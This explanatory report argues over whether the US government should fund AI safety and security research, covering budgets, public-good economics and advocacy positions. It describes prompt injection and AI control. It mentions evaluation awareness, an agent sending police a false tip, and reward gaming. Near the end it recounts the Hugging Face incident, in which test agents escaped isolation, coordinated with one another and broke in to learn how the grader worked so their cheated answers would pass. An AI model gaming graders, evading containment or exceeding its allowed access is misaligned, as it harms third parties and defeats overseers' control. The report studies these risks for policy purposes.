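# Whether the United States should lead in AI safety and security research, and how public money could support it

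## What AI safety and security research is, and what leading in it could mean

AI safety and security research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to protect those systems from theft and misuse. In the United States, the companies that build AI do much of this work and universities do some of it. Charitable donors and several federal agencies pay for a share. Supporters of a large federal program want the government to pay for much more of the research and try to make the country the leader in the field. Others would leave most of the research to companies and donors, or share it among countries, and some think limits on AI development have to come before more research.

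### Safety and security

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. For example, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A safety researcher would want to know why the agent did that and how to train or supervise future agents to prevent it.

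AI security research aims to protect AI systems, and the computers they run on, from theft, tampering and manipulation. Theft usually means copying the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which gives the thief the model itself. A security researcher might design a data center so that no single employee could take the weights out. RAND, a research institute, grades such defenses from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker they can withstand. SL5 defenses can withstand the most capable states.

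*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering deliberate attacks. In its analogy, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may garble. She adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob computes it again to see whether the two match. This catches accidental errors, but not tampering by an attacker who rewrites the message and recomputes the checksum to fit. To detect that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The message Bob receives is wrong in both cases, but the remedies have little in common.

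The two fields overlap when someone tricks a model into doing harm. Suppose an agent reads its owner's email, and a stranger emails an instruction to forward the owner's bank statements. If the agent obeys, it has done something its owner never intended, and the stranger has taken control of it. Researchers call this prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes attackers who hijack agents by leaving instructions where the agents will find them. Lin and colleagues classify prompt injection as a security problem, but add that flaws in a model's aims can make it too trusting and so easier to trick.

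In other cases, the two fields deal with different problems. If a model has learned the wrong aims in training, so that it tries to please its graders instead of doing the job, better data center security won't help, because the trouble starts when its rightful owners use it. If a foreign intelligence service copies a well-behaved model, the good behavior may last only until the service retrains it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that safeguards are relatively easy to remove from a model once its weights are public. Someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads public ones.

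Models that undermine human control fit this scheme badly. Bengio and colleagues describe them as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. No outside attacker is involved, so by the test of intent this is a safety problem. But defenders have to think like security engineers, since the model may exploit any gap they leave.

Usage also varies. As Lin and colleagues point out, the *International AI Safety Report* counts preventing malicious use as part of safety, and some researchers also include defenses against attack. A dollar total for "AI safety research" therefore doesn't mean much unless readers know who decided which work to count.

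### Interpretability, robustness, control and assurance

Interpretability research explains a model's behavior by studying what happens inside it. Developers train a modern model by adjusting its weights until the outputs are good, rather than writing its rules by hand, so they have no readable account of how it works. A researcher might look for the internal pattern that becomes active when a model deceives a user, then suppress it and see whether the answer changes. Some people use the word "interpretability" more loosely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of federal grants, gives the example of a project to find which features of a résumé make a ranking program score it well. A researcher can learn a lot about that without looking inside the program, by changing the résumé and watching the score.

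Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Ordinary robustness is the ability to handle difficult conditions that arise by chance, such as a sudden downpour that obscures a self-driving car's camera. An attacker picks the worst input available and looks for another once the developer has fixed that failure. A common defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and train it to respond correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that this can make a model less accurate on harmless inputs.

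AI control means methods for keeping an AI system's actions within set limits even if its aims are wrong. For instance, a second model might read every command an agent issues and hold back any that touches the company's backups until a person approves it. The developer doesn't have to assume that training worked. That is the difference from alignment, the attempt to give the model the right aims and behavior in the first place. (Bengio and colleagues use "control" more broadly, for any monitoring of a finished system with intervention where needed.)

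AI assurance is the set of methods for justifying confidence that an AI system is reliable and secure. According to Bengio and colleagues, engineers have to specify the behavior they want, check that this is what users or society need (validation), and check that the finished system meets the specification (verification). Verification is difficult. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier tests of a flight-booking agent would check only whether the final booking was correct. An agent can make a huge mistake along the way and still pass such a test. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates models, saw this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

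### Basic and applied research

Basic research seeks understanding without a particular use in view, while applied research seeks a definite practical result. In AI, the two are hard to separate. Interpretability research seems basic because it studies how trained networks work, but it could also have a direct practical use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that interpretability results, if certain enough, could inform decisions about whether to deploy a model.

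Equipment blurs the line further, because some of the behavior that safety researchers want to understand may appear only in the largest models, which companies own. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announces a federal program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. In it, the program's manager, Matthew Marge, says the research needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work, and is difficult for a company or a university to pursue alone. The program starts from 15 research challenges, which its organizers plan to revisit every six months, a very short horizon for foundational science. Labels for research are also imprecise. When the Federation of American Scientists sorted a sample of 500 federal grants by purpose, its analysts gave some of them a second or third purpose and acknowledged that many of the decisions were judgment calls.

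The distinction still matters for deciding who should pay. A basic finding is often a public good. Many people can use it at once and it is hard to charge for, so markets tend to supply too little of it. Economists call the benefit to people who did not pay for the research a spillover. The opposite worry is crowding out, in which public spending replaces private spending that would have happened anyway.

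### Who does the work and who pays

The frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable current models (frontier models) and own the computing power needed to study them. Universities do foundational research and train the people who later work in the field. Donors such as Schmidt Sciences make research grants, sometimes to people who also have government money. For example, Lin and colleagues thank both Schmidt Sciences and a federal agency for supporting their paper.

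That agency is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which makes grants for scientific research and education. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page also lists the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that gives researchers computing power, data and access to models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pays for high-risk work with military uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, does research and testing and writes guidelines and standards, according to its *Super intelligence* page (2017). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*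 (Edwards, 2026). CAISI's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Energy Department's national laboratories run supercomputers, and the order in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the department to make them available for research. Congress creates programs by law and decides how much money they get.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), SI for now has the meaning that AI already had in federal law, and only Congress can change that definition. Under the U.S.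 Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people can qualify, so the term covers much simpler systems than the new name suggests. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds human ability at any cognitive work. This report uses AI and CAISI, except in titles.

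### How Congress funds a program

Federal money for research takes two laws. An authorization permits a program and suggests a sum. An appropriation provides the money.

If Congress passed a law creating an AI assurance program at NSF and authorizing $100 million for its first year, the sponsors could announce a $100 million program, but NSF couldn't yet pay any researchers from it. Some months later, Congress might pass the bill that divides up the year's spending and give the program $10 million. NSF could then spend only that amount, because Congress never provided the other $90 million. The following year the program might get the full amount or nothing, which is a problem for a laboratory that wants to take on a doctoral student for five years.

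A president can't get around this by executive order. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

An agency with funding still has to choose how to pay it out. Grants are the familiar way, but some agencies can also use other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Whether $100 million was a sensible figure is a separate question. One way to approach it is break-even analysis, which means working out how large a benefit must be to justify a given cost.

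### Four meanings of "lead"

Trump's January 2025 order on AI commits the United States to sustaining and enhancing its "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). A country could dominate AI, with the best models and the richest companies, and still trail in research on making those models safe.

Leading in the research itself could mean that the country spends the most on it, or that its researchers make the most discoveries. It could also mean setting the standards that others adopt, or coordinating the work of other countries. A country can do some of these without the others. Singapore is not the biggest spender on AI, but in May 2026 it brought together participants from 13 countries to agree on research priorities. More than 100 people contributed to the resulting document by Bengio and colleagues. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and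 Huawei, and officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. None is listed as working for a US government agency.

The United States has the leading AI companies, but it spends less than Britain on its government testing office. The Associated Press reported that the American office, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of UK AISI. This comparison leaves out everything else the two governments fund.

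NIST has its clearest role in standards. In November 2026 it released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* for public comment; "uplift" is the usual word for how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Earlier that year, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, CAISI began work on standards for AI agents, partly to promote US leadership in international standards bodies. A standard can be cheap to write compared with a large research program, but it makes a country a leader only if foreign companies and governments use it.

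Congress can increase spending, but it can't guarantee discoveries, which depend on who does the research and which models they can access. Nor can it make other governments accept an American standard or attend an American meeting. Being first to a discovery may matter less in safety than in the technology race. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can share a good deal of safety research without losing much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. If so, a safety method from a laboratory in London or Beijing could protect Americans about as well as one from California, as long as its inventors publish it and American companies use it.

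## What the United States government spends on this research

The federal government does not publish a total for AI safety and security research. Its total for all AI research was about $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. Safety and security probably get a small part of that. The evidence is one hand count of National Science Foundation grants, now several years old, and a few lines in recent budget documents.

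### Federal AI research as a whole

The official figures come from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science across agencies. Its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) divides federal computing research into 12 subject areas, including AI. Agencies also estimate how much of their spending in the other 11 areas supports AI. For example, if a robotics program spends a quarter of its money on the robots' learning software, that quarter can count as AI research.

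| Agency, fiscal 2025 (estimates, in millions of dollars) | AI as the main subject | AI within other research | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Institutes of Health | 289 | 976 | 1,265 |
| NSF | 549 | 341 | 890 |
| Energy Department | 481 | 165 | 646 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 0 | 158 | 158 |
| Agriculture Department | 102 | 9 | 111 |
| NIST | 47 | 8 | 56 |
| Other civilian agencies | 135 | 76 | 211 |
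| All agencies except the Pentagon | 1,604 | 1,733 | 3,337 |
| Pentagon, including DARPA | 754 | 101 | 855 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The Energy Department's total includes $86 million for its nuclear weapons agency, so "non-defense" is a slightly loose name for the $3.3 billion.)

The National Institutes of Health spends the most, but more than three-quarters of its AI money goes to projects that are mainly about something else. Developing a program to find tumors in scans counts as AI research, for example, though it may teach researchers nothing about whether a frontier model will follow its instructions. NIST, which houses CAISI, accounts for less than 2% of the non-defense total.

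In 2021, an official commission, the National Security Commission on AI, urged Congress to double funding for non-defense AI research every year, to $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Actual spending in 2025 was about a fifth of that year's target and a tenth of the 2026 target. CSIS concedes that the original goal may no longer be feasible while federal research budgets are shrinking.

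For fiscal 2026, the White House requested just over $2.8 billion for AI research, including the Pentagon's, about a third less than the 2025 estimate. Agencies tend to spend more on computing research than they request, according to the National Science and Technology Council, so part of the gap may come from comparing a request with an estimate. Congress also rejected most of the large science cuts in the request, so the final figure for 2026 is likely to be higher.

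The commission's target was for AI research in general, so a government could meet it by paying for better crop forecasts and medical software without increasing spending on safety research.

### Why safety and security have no line of their own

The National Science and Technology Council lists six focus areas within AI research. One is the security and resilience of AI systems, which includes making models easier to interpret, control and steer, and defending them against manipulation and data leaks. But the council gives no dollar amount for any of the six. Agencies report their spending by broad subject, so a grant to explain a model's behavior and a grant to make training cheaper both appear under AI.

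Cybersecurity is a separate subject area, with $834 million in fiscal 2025, of which agencies counted $200 million as related to AI. That $200 million is probably not the federal budget for AI security research, because the council counts work as related to AI if it supports or advances AI capabilities. A project that trains an AI system to spot break-ins at a power company could qualify, as could one that protects a model's weights from theft.

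A better label would solve only part of the problem. An agency that funds a project to make a drone's vision system more reliable in smoke could reasonably classify it as robustness research, robotics or disaster relief.

### A hand count of NSF grants

The official accounts don't separate out this research, so the Federation of American Scientists tried to identify it by reading grants. Its analysts looked at NSF's computing directorate, which funds most of the agency's AI research. They searched the public award database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, removed the grants that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by main purpose.

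Some grants aimed to make AI more capable, and others applied it to another field, such as climatology. The analysts classed the rest as "trustworthy AI", which they divided into robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. Between 10% and 15% of the AI money went to these four subjects each year, with no clear trend. Robustness averaged about 6%, while interpretability and fairness got about 2% each. Privacy rose from below 1% in 2018 to 5% or 6% in 2022 (the federation gives both figures). Including grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the overall share to roughly 18%.

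Only robustness and interpretability fall clearly within safety and security research as this report uses the term. Together they got about 8%. If that share held across all of NSF's AI research in fiscal 2025, it would come to around $70 million.

That number is only a rough guide. The sample had only 100 grants a year, and some of them turned out not to be about AI. An interpretability share of 2% could come from one or two grants, and a single large award could change it a lot. The robustness category also included work on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, which involved neither attackers nor frontier models. The last grants in the sample date from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and NSF's priorities may have changed a good deal since.

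The federation also found that NSF's dedicated programs for trustworthy AI had about $20 million a year, compared with nearly $800 million for all its AI research. If the sample is roughly right, researchers won most of their money for this work in NSF's general competitions. A cut to those competitions would therefore hurt safety research even if Congress didn't cut any program with "safe" or "trustworthy" in its name.

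### What Congress gave NIST and CAISI for fiscal 2026

In January 2026, Congress passed a spending law that covers both NIST and NSF, by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the law's explanatory statement directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could follow the direction and still give CAISI less.

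Congress also told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported. This is partly security work, since testing a foreign model may reveal hidden weaknesses, and partly a way to find out which country is ahead. The other $45 million or so supports NIST's wider AI work, and the explanatory language doesn't divide it between safety and more ordinary measurement.

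The same law gave the NAIRR pilot $30 million through NSF. Safety researchers can use the pilot alongside everyone else.

In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST's AI work and CAISI (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the safety research group FAR.AI and the software company Workday. They wanted Congress to fund work including interpretability, testing and security, but they didn't propose a figure.

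### The fiscal 2027 budget so far

The president's request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, would cut general science heavily and expand CAISI. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a July hearing, describes the request. The House and Senate appropriations committees have since responded with their own versions.

| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027 request | House committee's bill | Senate draft |
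| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| NIST's AI work | at least $55 million | $73 million | not in summary | not in summary |
| CAISI | up to $10 million | $27 million | not in summary | not in summary |

The president's fiscal 2027 request would cut NSF's budget by 55%. The agency estimates that it would then fund 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%. The request includes $655 million for AI at NSF, less than in fiscal 2025. Congress can authorize far more than an agency actually receives. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, nearly five times what the president requested.

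Most of the proposed cut to NIST has little to do with AI, though the cut looks just as severe. Of the $993 million reduction, $663 million is funding for one-time projects that members of Congress added to the 2026 budget. Another $175 million would come from closing a program that advises small manufacturers.

NIST's AI work would get $17 million more, while its quantum and biotechnology work would shrink. The increase would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI positions. About $11 million of the new money would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would help CAISI research and publish evaluations of frontier models. The administration presents the expansion as a way to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad, so some of it may not be safety research.

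The House Appropriations Committee rejected the deepest cuts. It approved its bill 32 to 28 on May 13, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The totals in the table come from the committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. In their own summary, the committee's Democrats put NIST's research funding at $725 million excluding local projects, about $119 million less than in fiscal 2026.

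The House committee also wants NSF to give priority to AI and quantum computing and encourages it to support research on AI's implications for society, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association that represents social scientists. NSF could follow both instructions without funding research on interpretability or control, for example by funding work on faster algorithms and studies of the job market.

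The Senate bill would keep NSF's budget about level, according to a summary by the Appropriations Committee's Republican majority, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bill is dated November 12 and is still marked as a draft for the committee's use (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

None of these proposals is law yet. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's analysis from November 24, reported that the House had passed three of the year's 12 spending bills and the Senate none. Agencies are running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps most funding near fiscal 2026 levels until December 11. Congress has therefore not yet funded CAISI's proposed increase.

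Akin expects the Senate drafts to be used in negotiations rather than to go through committee and a floor vote. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate committee, wants another short stopgap funding bill until then. That would give the new majority more say over the final amounts, although the final bill would still need 60 Senate votes and the president's signature.

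### Britain, companies and donors

The Associated Press's comparison of CAISI with its British counterpart implies a budget of about $80 million for UK AISI. Even with the $27 million the president requested, CAISI would have about a third as much. Neither figure includes research spending at other agencies.

CSIS puts private investment in AI in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the government's funding for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025. Most of this money has nothing to do with safety. Companies use it mainly for late-stage research and for turning research into products. But if, for illustration, even one dollar in a thousand went to safety research, that would be $109 million, more than ten times CAISI's budget. The real share can't be worked out from the investment total.

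| What the figure covers | Year | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US non-defense AI research | Fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | National Science and Technology Council |
| The 2021 commission's target for the same research | Fiscal 2026 | $32 billion | CSIS |
| NSF's AI research | Fiscal 2025 | $890 million | National Science and Technology Council |
| NSF's dedicated programs for trustworthy AI | Early 2020s | about $20 million a year | Federation of American Scientists |
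| NIST's AI work | Fiscal 2026 | at least $55 million | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | Federal Budget IQ |
| UK AISI | 2026 | about $80 million | Associated Press |
| Private investment in AI in the US | 2024 | more than $109 billion | CSIS |

The table has no row for what companies and donors spend on safety, because neither the federal accounts nor the investment total separates it. Company spending would also be hard to separate, because training a chatbot to refuse to help build a weapon is both safety work and part of finishing a product for sale. One accountant might count the whole training run, while another might count only the safety team's salaries. Donors can add up their grants more easily, but they still have to decide whether a fellowship or a policy conference counts as research.

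The figures in the table also measure different things. The $3.3 billion is an estimate of research budgets, the $32 billion is a recommendation, and the $109 billion is investment, which can pay for offices and advertising as well as research. The figures are also for different years. Some rows overlap, because CAISI's money is part of NIST's and NSF's is part of the non-defense total. Adding the rows would therefore count some dollars twice.

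Equal research budgets may not buy the same amount of work, since a university group may have to rent the kind of computers that a frontier company already owns.

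## The case for a large federal research program

Supporters of a large federal program argue that much AI safety and security research benefits people who don't pay for it, so companies do too little of it. They add that companies racing each other put capability first, and that the research is often too slow and uncertain for private investors. They argue that the federal government can fund this work and has advantages that no company or donor has. They also expect the country that invents the methods to have the most influence over international standards.

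### Who makes the case

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) puts the most weight on safety. Its *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* argues that developers can't yet make frontier models reliable enough for intelligence agencies and other high-risk users, and that Congress should fund the science needed to do so. As a first step, ARI wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act. This is a Senate bill for prize competitions in interpretability and adversarial robustness, according to AIP's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a physics institute's bill tracker.

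*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo, focuses more on adoption. Kraprayoon cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI, and warns that distrust will slow uses that could help the economy.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, emphasize military competition. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) predicts that trust will replace capability as the main limit on military AI, so the advantage will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on.

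Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) ask for basic research and shared computing power in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a paper from the Computing Research Association, which represents academic computing. They warn that China already leads in the number of papers at top AI venues. Nearly all of them work at universities, which would probably receive much of the money.

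The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, convened a commission on AI whose members included executives from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic. The council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) treats public trust as a condition for competing with China.

These supporters propose very different sums, so an argument that justifies the smallest program may not justify the largest. The commission endorses the old goal of $32 billion a year for all non-defense AI research. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to assurance and security. That would be $165 million to $330 million of the $3.3 billion in non-defense spending, with no new money. A second FAS memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes an expanded CAISI costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus setup costs.

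### Why one company won't pay

Suppose a $100 million research project would produce a reliable way to catch an AI agent cheating at its task. Five companies could use the method, and each would gain $30 million from it. A company that paid for the project alone would lose $70 million, so none would fund it. Yet together the five would gain $150 million, $50 million more than the project's cost.

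The project fails because the company that pays for it can't charge the others. If it could sell the method to each of its four rivals for $25 million, it would make a $30 million profit. Companies do sell some security products this way. A finding such as "this way of training makes models cheat" is much harder to sell, because anyone who hears it can use it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, work out a general version for benchmarks, the standard tests that people use to compare AI models. Let *V*(*B*) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity *B*, and let *C*(*I*) be the cost of investing an amount *I* in it. Society does best by investing until the extra value just equals the extra cost:

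*V*′(*B*) × *dB*/*dI* = *C*′(*I*)

A private producer who keeps only a share α of the value stops earlier, when

α × *V*′(*B*) × *dB*/*dI* = *C*′(*I*)

In the five-company example, each company gets 30/150 of the benefit, so α is 0.2. A company with that share stops spending when another dollar would still bring society five dollars of value. It leaves undone the work that would return between one and five dollars to society for each dollar spent.

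The shortfall depends on α, which varies a lot between problems. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that hurt their own earnings, such as a chatbot that treats customers badly or a self-driving car that crashes. For those problems, α may be close to 1. It is probably much lower when agents from several companies interact and cause a failure that nobody clearly has to pay for. The public-good argument therefore supports funding particular kinds of safety research rather than AI safety as a whole.

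### What changes if companies cooperate

The five companies could split the cost without public money. Each would pay $20 million and gain $30 million, coming out $10 million ahead. But if the group publishes its results, a company can do better by not contributing.

| Companies that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each | Gain to a company that stays out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $20 million | $10 million | none stay out |
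| 4 | $25 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $33 million | a loss of $3 million | $30 million, if the project goes ahead |
| 1 | $100 million | a loss of $70 million | $30 million, if the project goes ahead |

If one of the five companies stays out, the other four still have reason to continue. If two stay out, the remaining three would lose money and the project would collapse. The group could prevent this by sharing results only with members, but then universities and new companies couldn't use them either.

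A consortium may also turn down projects whose benefits go mostly to others. Suppose a project costs $200 million and would bring the five companies $150 million and their customers another $200 million. The total benefit would be $350 million, but the companies would lose $50 million. If a government paid slightly more than $50 million, the companies could profitably cover the rest. The public-good argument therefore often supports sharing the cost. Kraprayoon proposes something like this, with a consortium led by DARPA and NSF in which companies contribute computing power and access to their models, and keep the commercial rights to what they develop.

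National governments face the same problem as the companies, because other countries can use published research for free. If the United States spends $100 million on research worth $150 million to the world, Americans must get more than two-thirds of the benefit for the country to gain more than it spends. In the original example, four American companies would together gain $120 million, which is enough, but three would gain only $90 million. The break-even share is the cost divided by the total benefit, so it would fall to 10% if the research were worth $1 billion.

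The American share of the benefit is probably high, since the leading companies are American and so are many of their customers. Americans also benefit from some foreign uses of the method, such as when a company in another country uses it to stop its agents from breaking into American servers.

### Companies in a race

An agent that cheats is a poor product, so companies have commercial reasons to make their models behave well, as CNAS acknowledges in *Off Target*. But hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible signs that one model is better than another. A manager may find it hard to justify taking researchers and computers away from the next release to study a problem that might not appear for two years. ARI adds that personal rivalries among executives and geopolitical pressure also lead companies to put capability ahead of safety.

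Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) also warns that companies in a hurry can neglect protection against serious risks. It adds that untrustworthy models drive customers away. If customers reliably avoided such models, companies would already have a strong reason to be careful. The two claims fit together only if customers can't tell which models are safe or find out too late. CNAS gives some support for this, noting that outsiders struggle to judge whether a developer's alignment work is adequate.

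Public research can make safety methods cheaper, but it doesn't stop AI companies from competing with each other. A company may still reject a free method if using it would delay a release or make a model slower.

### Slow and uncertain work

Taufer and colleagues' main example of long-term research is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, with rewards for success. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton did foundational work on it decades before it became central to leading AI systems, and NSF grants supported Barto's research. In 2025 the two won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing.

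Reinforcement learning is a good example of a spillover from publicly funded research, though not of safety research. It made models more capable, but it is also how they learn to cheat for rewards. Public money can produce important AI research, some of which creates new safety problems.

The long horizon is also awkward for supporters who stress urgency. ARI points out that interpretability explains only parts of a model's behavior and that no defense reliably withstands attack. If the answers take 30 years, they will come too late for the models that agencies are deploying now. The case is probably strongest for work that would take a few years, which is too long for a company facing its next release but short enough to affect the models that follow.

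### What the government can add

The United States has plenty of private money for AI. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) puts US private investment in 2024 at almost 12 times China's, but argues that commercial incentives leave certain kinds of research underfunded. It also argues that government can offer neutrality, continuity and access to classified information.

Classified access is the most distinctive of these. A company may not know which foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its model or how. Officials who do know can choose research problems based on those threats. They can also run tests that depend on weapons information too dangerous to publish.

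The government also has needs that most customers don't share. CNAS notes in *Off Target* that developers generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while a military model may have to withhold information from people without clearance or deceive an enemy when authorized. Teaching a model to do these things only when it should is a harder alignment problem, and the government is the obvious customer to pay for research on it.

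Continuity is a weaker claim, since NSF still doesn't know its budget for a fiscal year that began in October.

The country also has many large universities, but their researchers lack equipment. A Stanford report cited by the Atlantic Council's commission found that academics with access to AI chips typically have one to eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. An official task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), but its annual funding is now about 7% of the recommended average.

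Finally, the leading AI companies are subject to American law, but this helps researchers only if Congress requires the companies to give them access to their models or the companies agree to do so. A grant to researchers doesn't give the companies a reason to agree. As Taufer and colleagues observe, large companies have little incentive to give resources to outsiders who might compete with them.

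### Standards, trust and adoption

CNAS argues in *Securing America's AI Future* that countries with the best technical and policy frameworks will have more influence over international standards, and will benefit economically and politically. For example, if NIST develops a good test of whether an AI agent stays within its permissions, American companies could help design it and be the first to use it. If Japan or Brazil later required such a test, adopting the American one would be easier than inventing another, and American companies would already pass it.

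The Atlantic Council's commission wants the United States to lead in this way through NIST. A bipartisan House draft would have NIST and the Energy Department promote American standards abroad and counter adversaries' influence, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft's plans for cooperation expressly exclude China. Excluding China makes sense if the goal is American influence, but less sense if it is to make frontier models safe wherever companies build them.

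A country needs more than the leading AI companies to lead on standards. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of government AI safety institutes, which Britain now leads.

One argument for the program concerns public trust in AI. In polls cited by the Atlantic Council's commission, 38% of Americans said they were excited about AI products, compared with around 80% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. The commission concludes that the United States can't compete effectively if Americans see AI mainly as a threat.

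But the polls don't show that safety research would change people's minds. The commission's list of public worries includes uncontrolled warfare, but also jobs, children, the environment and energy bills, which better interpretability wouldn't lower. Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from using AI, either. In a survey the commission cites, more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used it at least weekly, even as their anger about it grew.

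The argument is stronger for institutions with a lot to lose. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) points out that AI's value depends on the benefit left after the costs of accidents and misuse. A bank that saves $10 million a year with AI agents and then loses $12 million in one failure would have been better off without them. A method that prevented the failure would be worth paying for even if public opinion never changed.

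Even so, some large institutions aren't waiting for better assurance. CNAS quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which says that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. That position makes alignment research more urgent, but also suggests that distrust isn't yet what limits military use.

### The Hugging Face incident

ARI's main example comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Without being told to, the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, and over several days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.

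OpenAI (2026) first said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions, and ARI gives the same explanation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found a different motive. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. About 700 agents took part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says OpenAI's own grader didn't check how the agents had found their answers, so the break-in gained them nothing.

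Much of this looks like carelessness. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using the improvised message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

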